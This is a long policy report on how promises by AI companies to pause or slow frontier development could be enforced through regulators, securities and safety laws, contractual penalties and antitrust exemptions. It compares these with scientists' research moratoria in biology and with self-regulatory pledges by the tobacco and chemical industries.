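The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. In October, the FTC subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded that the company's executives testify, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety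 probe* (Curi, 2026).

A subpoena requests evidence and doesn't mean that either company has broken the law. The inquiry is also a poor guide to what would happen if a company ended a pause early, because the president appoints the FTC's commissioners and President Trump opposes slowing down.

Securities law also lets investors sue a company over false statements. Those who can trace their shares to a public offering don't have to prove intent if the registration statement contained a material falsehood. Other investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Damages can reach billions of dollars, but courts tend to dismiss claims based on general statements such as "we take safety seriously".

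Investors can recover only what they lost. If Anthropic secretly started its next training run in December, the resulting model might raise the share price, and its shareholders would have no losses to claim. Concealing a dangerous incident is different because the share price is likely to fall when the truth comes out. Investors might even sue Anthropic for slowing down, arguing that the October filing had led them to expect no slowdown unless rivals joined. Their case would be weak if the slowdown lasted six weeks but more serious if it lasted a year.

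Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to disclose little beyond the risks to investors, so it is an unreliable way to protect the public.

### Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

Some newer laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and penalise them for departing from it.

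| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who can act | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| What they must prove | The developer broke its own framework, failed to report an incident, or made a materially false statement about its risks | Similar breaches | The developer failed in its legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks |
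| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has enacted a third state law of this kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

The American fines are tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue, which comes to $1 million about every eight minutes on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. A year of revenue at that rate would expose the company to a European fine of up to $2 billion. That would match the penalty needed in the example at the start of this section, but only if the Commission imposed the maximum.

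A company can also avoid California's penalty by changing its promise before breaking it. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps two documents, a compliance framework written for SB 53 and the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Amodei announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait in an essay. Unless Anthropic adds them to its compliance framework, California could probably act only if the company lied about them and the lie concerned how it manages catastrophic risks.

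In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute shows how a developer can use its own unclear drafting as a defence.

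Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover OpenAI's hack in the summer, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Enforcement depends heavily on insiders, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees the law protects. California still has choices to make about how to implement the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects them to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

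The EU code comes closest to a legal pause clause. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, agree to keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way of complying with the AI Act, which also binds companies that refuse to sign. The Commission can demand evidence, test a model and order it off the European market, which could hurt a developer more than a fine. The Commission has the least power over models that a company keeps for its own researchers, because the Act mainly covers models on the market.

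All the laws that apply to a company's promises penalise it for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to promise less by specifying some of the promises that companies must make.

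Ordinary accident liability instead applies when someone is harmed. A victim who sues must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a broken safety promise would help show this. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough by itself. One reason is that the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and beyond that point greater harm would cost the company nothing more.

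### Penalties that a company could arrange for itself

A company can make its promise to slow down more believable by agreeing in advance to a penalty for breaking it. The simplest way is a contract to pay a third party, such as a charity, if the company resumes work too early. The charity could then sue without showing that the public had suffered any harm. However, American courts will not enforce a payment meant purely as a punishment. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and a charity has no obvious loss when a company trains a model.

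A loan can avoid this problem by tying its interest rate to the promise. The Italian electricity company Enel has sold bonds whose interest rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point if it misses an environmental target. It missed its emissions target for 2023 and had to pay the higher rate. If an AI company borrowed $20 billion on terms that added one percentage point for breaking a promised pause, breaking the pause would add $200 million a year to its interest bill.

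A forfeitable deposit is more direct because nobody has to win a lawsuit or collect a fine. The company gives money to a trustee, who returns it when the pause ends or gives it away if an evaluator certifies a breach. In the earlier example, the penalty had to be $2 billion because the chance of detection was one in four. If evaluators inside the company raised that chance to 80%, a deposit of $625 million would be enough.

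Deposits are also unusually good costly signals. At 4%, a company that put up $2 billion for six weeks and kept its word would lose about $9 million in interest, while one that cheated would risk the whole sum. The forfeited money should not go to a rival or to the evaluator, since either would then gain from a finding of breach. No frontier developer is known to have posted such a deposit, although Anthropic could easily afford one.

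The strongest device is to let an outside body decide whether the company may resume, because this can prevent a breach instead of penalizing it. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to agree with a shareholder not to take a particular step without another body's approval. Anthropic could use such an agreement to require the consent of the Trust or an evaluator before its next training run. The companies that rent it chips could also agree not to supply a large run until it had that consent.

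The protection would fail if the parties could quietly cancel the agreement, so the outside body would also need a veto over changes to it. The closest existing arrangement is the OpenAI committee that can stop releases, but it belongs to OpenAI's own parent. A company might reasonably hesitate, since an overly cautious outside body could ruin it. The company could limit that risk by choosing a narrow exit condition and an expiry date for the veto.

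### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Antitrust law may punish rivals for keeping a promise to slow down together. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plain agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is normally illegal whatever its purpose, while courts judge looser cooperation, such as setting a technical standard, by its effects on competition. The federal government, the states and private parties can sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break antitrust law.

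Four subscribers to AI services filed the first case on 18 September 2026, six days after the four leaders backed a slower pace. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement that makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

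The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and public endorsements of the same idea by several executives are weak proof of one. Altman may have helped the plaintiffs in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Asked why the leaders did not meet to make a plan, he said he expected them to and declined to "pre-announce private discussions", Oreskovic reported. The plaintiffs would still have to show that those discussions produced a commitment.

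Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law if AI developers agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that price competition would make engineering dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. An agreement to share test results could probably survive a legal challenge, because it need not reduce competition. An agreement to build less capable models for six months is much closer to what the engineers did. Joint pledges can face similar challenges in other countries and industries. Brazil's competition authority, for example, has challenged one made by soy traders.

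This conflicts with what makes a joint pledge credible, because companies sustain restraint in the repeated game the same way they sustain a cartel. Clearer terms, monitoring and penalties give rivals more reason to trust the pledge, but they also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that an agreement exists.

Amodei and Altman disagree about whether to wait for the government. Amodei wrote in September that it should mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", as Huamani reported. They may have had different activities in mind. According to ABC News, Altman was talking about addressing AI safety, much of which OpenAI can do alone, whereas Amodei also wanted common limits on the rate of progress. Altman is probably right that companies can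 work with evaluators and share safety research without waiting, and Amodei is probably right that a joint limit on training needs the government's involvement.

Companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

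The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) but did not name them. Most rejected a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

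Guidance would not be enough for a joint pause. A business review letter describes the department's intentions and does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if the companies had obtained such a letter. An effective exemption needs a statute that protects the companies from those suits too. To prevent abuse, the exemption should cover only named activities, forbid discussion of prices or customers, require officials to be present at the companies' discussions, make its terms public and expire on a fixed date. It should also prevent the largest developers from setting limits that bind only their smaller rivals.

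Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An AI slowdown might not qualify as preparation for national defence, and the president would have to support it.

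## Research moratoria declared by scientists

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. They had no inspectors and could not fine anyone, yet nobody is known to have broken the moratorium before it ended seven months later. Scientists have since tried to hold back research in at least three other fields, with mixed results.

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu transmission | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
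|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for it | 11 biologists | 39 flu researchers; later the US government | An international summit; later, groups of scientists | 38 scientists |
| What stopped | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | Pregnancies from edited embryos, with one known exception | Early work towards a mirror cell |
| What it cost | Seven months, then expensive laboratories | A year; later, three years for some US projects | Little, as the method was not ready | Little, as success was at least a decade away |
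| Who checked | Nobody, then the main funder | Nobody, then the main funder | National regulators, unevenly | Nobody |
| How it ended | A vote by scientists, followed by rules | A second letter; later, a review system | Still in place | Still in place |
| The public's part | None until cities intervened | Very small | Promised, without a procedure | Some outsiders at meetings |

### Recombinant DNA

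Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning work that could have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made splicing DNA much easier, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the dangers.

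In its letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee admitted that its concern was "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that colleagues might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. Boyer and Cohen, who had as much to lose as anyone, both signed.

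Nobody inspected laboratories for compliance with the moratorium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, found that everyone observed it even though many disagreed with it, and attributed much of this to informal social pressure. Scientific rewards probably helped too. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) explains that scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing a full account that others can check. Anyone who secretly did a forbidden experiment would therefore have had to disclose it to get credit.

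About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. Berg chose the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described how the scientists might be sued if someone fell ill, which made them more determined to agree on something. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter that began the moratorium.

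The scientists still had little data on the hazards, so they relied on containment when they ended the pause. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules the following day. The full NIH guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and protective clothing (P4), and three levels of biological containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

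NIH could now withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. The rules did not bind companies, but Grace reports that companies generally followed them, and more rigorously than most universities did. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, admitted that they had used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it, which the rules prohibited. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

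The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The episode therefore never tested whether biologists would have permanently given up a promising technique if it had proved dangerous.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda and invited almost nobody to speak for the public. The group Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, but the participants never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private.

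*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, develops this criticism, arguing that scientists narrowed the subject to the risks they understood best, which obliged everyone else to defer to them. Asilomar concentrated on accidental laboratory escapes and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later became the subject of a long international fight over genetically modified crops. In an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut adds that such self-regulation may win scientists some freedom at first but eventually breeds distrust.

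Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, reply that they left ethics out deliberately because they had only a few days, the risk to health was urgent, and applications such as altering human genes were speculative. They also say the scientists' prudence helped to avoid restrictive national laws and produced guidelines that officials could relax as evidence accumulated. Berg and David Baltimore, a third organiser, told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions.

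This is a fair defence of a short agenda but a less convincing defence of who was invited, because how much risk the public should run is not a scientific question, even when the risk is an escaped bacterium. In testimony replayed in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the result to the tobacco industry writing its own safety guidelines.

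### The Cambridge review

King was speaking in June 1976 at a public hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The following month the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Harvard and MIT agreed to it at the council's request. The council later extended the halt, which lasted about seven months in all.

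Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped create the local rules for private companies' research, told Cambridge Day that some residents took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt. People may interpret a company's decision to pause its own work the same way.

Meanwhile, a board of citizens reviewed the research. In a letter to the council, the city manager wrote that he had appointed residents rather than experts because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and knowledgeable ones without preconceived views would be hard to find (City of Cambridge, 1976). The members included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. The board had access to the universities' safety committees and could hire its own consultants.

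Its members unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make those rules law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required weakened bacteria for all P3 experiments and banned more hazardous experiments. It also created a committee that could visit laboratories. Violators could be fined $200 a day and have their laboratories closed. The ordinance applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including those that NIH did not fund.

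Cambridge nearly passes this reference's test for public consent. A body representing the people nearest the risk heard the evidence, was free to refuse the work and kept the power to stop it. It could not represent people elsewhere, whom an escaped organism might also have reached. But its decision is good evidence that non-experts will not simply forbid whatever they do not understand.

Cambridge's rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away either. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), which describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler, says the rules gave companies and their lenders the certainty to build laboratories. When the city accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, the biotechnology company Biogen reminded it to restore them. Companies also came for the talent at Cambridge's universities, so the rules were not the only attraction.

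Some of the scientists who had called for the moratorium were less keen on binding law. Norton Zinder, who signed the 1974 letter, and other biologists lobbied New York's governor to veto a restrictive state bill in 1977, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The governor vetoed it, and a federal bill sponsored by Kennedy died in a House committee.

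### Bird flu that spreads between mammals

In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the work without the details that would let others repeat it.

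On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that for 60 days they would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They would continue to study strains found in nature. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments review their policies, but they did not say how much explanation or review would be enough.

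The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted just over a year. By then, the advisory board had changed its mind and both papers had appeared in full, so the pause had delayed new experiments but had not kept the alarming findings from being published. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared that the pause had met its aims. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the work, including the United States, to keep waiting. The public had little part in this decision, since the researchers had both set the aims and judged whether they had been met.

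The next pause came from a funder, the US government. In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents, including one in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the government stopped new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. Some researchers objected that it also delayed work on vaccines and on detecting dangerous strains.

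The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such projects before paying for them. Government reviewers then approved new H5N1 experiments by both laboratories without announcing it, and the public found out from a 2019 report in *Science*. The new system moved the decision from researchers to officials, but it gave outsiders little way to judge whether those officials were being careful.

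In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered that policy replaced and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, until the replacement was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which few universities could bear. The White House science office missed its 120-day deadline for the replacement. The order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding, because such research is the main gap in any pause that works through grants.

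### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person's descendants inherit the change. The CRISPR technique made such edits much easier, and in March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore proposed a temporary worldwide moratorium on using it this way.

That December an international summit organised by American, British and Chinese academies declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory work on embryos could continue if nobody used them to start a pregnancy. Like the Statement on Superintelligence ten years later, the declaration did not specify how anyone would establish that the public had agreed.

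He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, did not wait for either condition to be met. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. Several American scientists had known about the project and some had advised against it, but none had stopped it or made it public. By the time a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, a third edited child had been born.

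The summit's statement did not provide for monitoring, and it did not apply to a small group of people who knew one another, as the 1974 moratorium had. A single breach can alter a family's descendants, so it is little reassurance that thousands of scientists complied and one defied the statement, as supporters of self-regulation can point out.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for each country to forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and judged that its people broadly agreed. The proposal specified how long the ban would last, who could lift it and on what conditions, all of which the 2015 statement lacked or left vague. Baltimore was among those who disliked the word "moratorium", fearing that such a ban would be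 too rigid and hard to lift.

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Most of their members treat patients without making heritable changes, so the members would give up little and would protect their field from another scandal. Their support is still useful because they know the technology and many of the people who could misuse it.

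National law has probably done more than any of these appeals. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none expressly permitted them. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending bills to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos.

In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to prevent inherited disease. Both companies describe their current work as research. But a company whose business depends on edited embryos has a much stronger incentive to judge the safety evidence sufficient than a university scientist who can study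 something else.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that it could spread through ecosystems because it would have few natural enemies. They thought building one would take at least a decade.

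"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary, and asked funders not to support the attempt. The recommendation did not extend to mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting medicines. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Like Boyer and Cohen in 1974, she gave up her own project as well as asking others to stop theirs.

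Since then, philanthropists have funded further discussions through a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to consider where restrictions should begin. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which makes proteins in cells, would be useful for producing drugs but would also be an important step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes in China, has argued that a distant risk from mirror organisms is not a reason to stop research on mirror molecules. A restriction only on making complete mirror organisms would be the easiest to define, but it might come too late, since most of the knowledge needed to make one would already exist.

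Mirror life was also on the agenda in February 2025, when about 300 people, including artists, social scientists and representatives of indigenous organisations, met at Asilomar to discuss biotechnology. The meeting heard from more people than the 1975 Asilomar meeting but decided much less. It produced 27 "entreaties", in which the signatories ask other people to act but commit themselves to nothing. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these with the 1975 statement, in which scientists promised to restrain themselves and so gave NIH something it could turn into rules.

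### How far the comparison with AI holds

The usual explanation for the success of the 1974 moratorium is that few laboratories were involved, they shared a funder, and little money was at stake. Each reason is partly right.

Michael Imperiale, a virologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in the 1970s, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. That makes a pause on today's biology difficult. It matters less for the largest AI models, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them, far fewer than the number of institutions represented at Asilomar, where scientists came from 13 countries. A pause on smaller AI experiments would face something closer to the problem Imperiale describes.

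Most American biologists followed the guidelines because NIH, their shared funder, made compliance a condition of its grants, but they had already observed the earlier moratorium without any such pressure. Frontier developers rely on investors and customers, who mostly want faster progress. The companies that supply their chips and data centres could in principle attach conditions as NIH did, although they too earn more when development speeds up.

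Gene cloning already had commercial prospects in 1974, though they were smaller than AI's are now. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety and commercial ambitions from the start of the field. Scientists from Merck and General Electric attended Asilomar. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patents eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A short pause is therefore possible despite commercial hopes. But nobody in 1974 had committed, as Anthropic has, to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the expectation that the work would continue.

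The usual explanation omits the role of secrecy. Biologists had to publish to be rewarded, so a forbidden experiment was of little use to them if it stayed hidden. An AI company can train a model in private and use it to improve its products or its next model without describing how it made the model. In the two-company game, that lowers the chance of detection and raises the gain from cheating. A frontier developer therefore needs inspectors to keep the kind of promise that molecular biologists could keep without them.

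The biologists also asked for much less than many advocates of an AI pause do. They stopped two types of experiment for seven months and let the rest of molecular biology continue. A request to delay one training run, or not to use a new model in research on its successor, is similar in size. A request to halt all work on more capable AI for years would be far larger, and none of these four cases shows that scientists or companies would voluntarily agree to it.

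Timing may matter as much as size. Berg came to believe that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. The scientists warning about mirror life can still do this, because nobody is selling mirror bacteria. Commercial interests are already involved in frontier AI, where companies have more than a billion users.

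## Pledges made by other industries

Molecular biologists paused their experiments before anyone had made much money from them, but companies with shareholders and products on sale have also promised to hold back. In several cases, courts or researchers have assessed the results. A chemical industry programme has run for 37 years with little evidence that it reduced pollution. A pledge by soy traders protected a large area of rainforest for almost two decades, then collapsed days after a tax rule changed.

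### Tobacco

In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a joint response. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", promised to cooperate with public health authorities, and announced a committee to fund research on smoking. They also said they did not believe their products were harmful.

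The companies controlled the committee's money. Outsiders could not compare what the companies told smokers with what they knew, but a court eventually could. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the link between smoking and disease, although they acknowledged it in internal documents. Kessler held them liable for fraud under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. The government failed to prove some of its allegations, including that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

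The tobacco companies' Frank Statement probably did more harm than silence would have, because the research committee it announced let them say for years that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer. American adults smoked an average of about 3,500 cigarettes each in 1954 and about 4,300 in 1963, though the statement was only one of many influences on how much they smoked.

The tobacco industry made a second pledge in 1964, the year the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Within a month of Federal Trade Commission hearings on cigarette advertising, the companies announced their own code. They wanted to show Congress that they could regulate themselves, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. On paper, the code was stricter than most pledges by AI companies. It banned health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21, and its administrator,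 a former governor of New Jersey, could fine violators up to $100,000.

The code's terms were hard to interpret and enforce. The largest fine was less than 0.05% of the industry's annual advertising spending, which exceeded $200 million. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) describes how the companies went on citing the code as proof of their responsibility for decades. Kessler found that they had meanwhile "spent enormous resources tracking the behaviors and preferences" of people under 21, as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

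The judgment came 52 years after the Frank Statement. A company that discounts the future at 5% a year would value a $1 penalty 52 years away at about 8 cents. Kessler banned misleading terms such as "light" but said an appeal court's ruling prevented her from ordering the multibillion-dollar remedies the government wanted. Shops began displaying the court's corrective statements only in 2023. The industry's largest penalty came from lawsuits by American states over the medical costs of smoking. The companies settled most of these in 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising that courts could enforce.

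### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

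The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

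King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could work without sanctions. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so they could compare members with non-members from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies.

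A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity:

weight = 1 / (smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so releasing 2 pounds of arsenic counts as much as releasing 10,000 pounds of the alcohol. A plant's score for each year was its actual emissions minus an estimate of what a plant of its size, making the same kind of product, would normally release. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. This kept a company from being rated a heavy polluter merely because it was large or made a product that always involves high emissions.

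Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as one would expect if poor performers join to borrow the reputation of the others. Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

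The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990, once Responsible Care had begun. But members improved no faster than they had before, and the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. The association could truthfully have cited the industry-wide trend, and without a comparison with non-members, the pledge would have looked like a success. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have had less room to improve because they reported their emissions more carefully at the start.

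*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier companies tend to join. Its method required a factor that made a company more likely to join but did not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. One candidate was the characteristics of the company's other plants. If trouble at plant B pushes a company into the programme, researchers can see what happens next at plant A. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, the study found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The method fails if the same bad management causes both the trouble at B and the pollution at A, so the finding that membership brought no benefit is more reliable than the exact figure.

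*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership did reduce accidents, by about 69%. This is probably because an explosion stops production and makes the news, so companies already wanted to prevent accidents and could use what other members taught them, whereas much pollution harms only people outside the plant. If this is right, a voluntary programme can help companies do what is already in their interest, but does little when the benefits go to other people.

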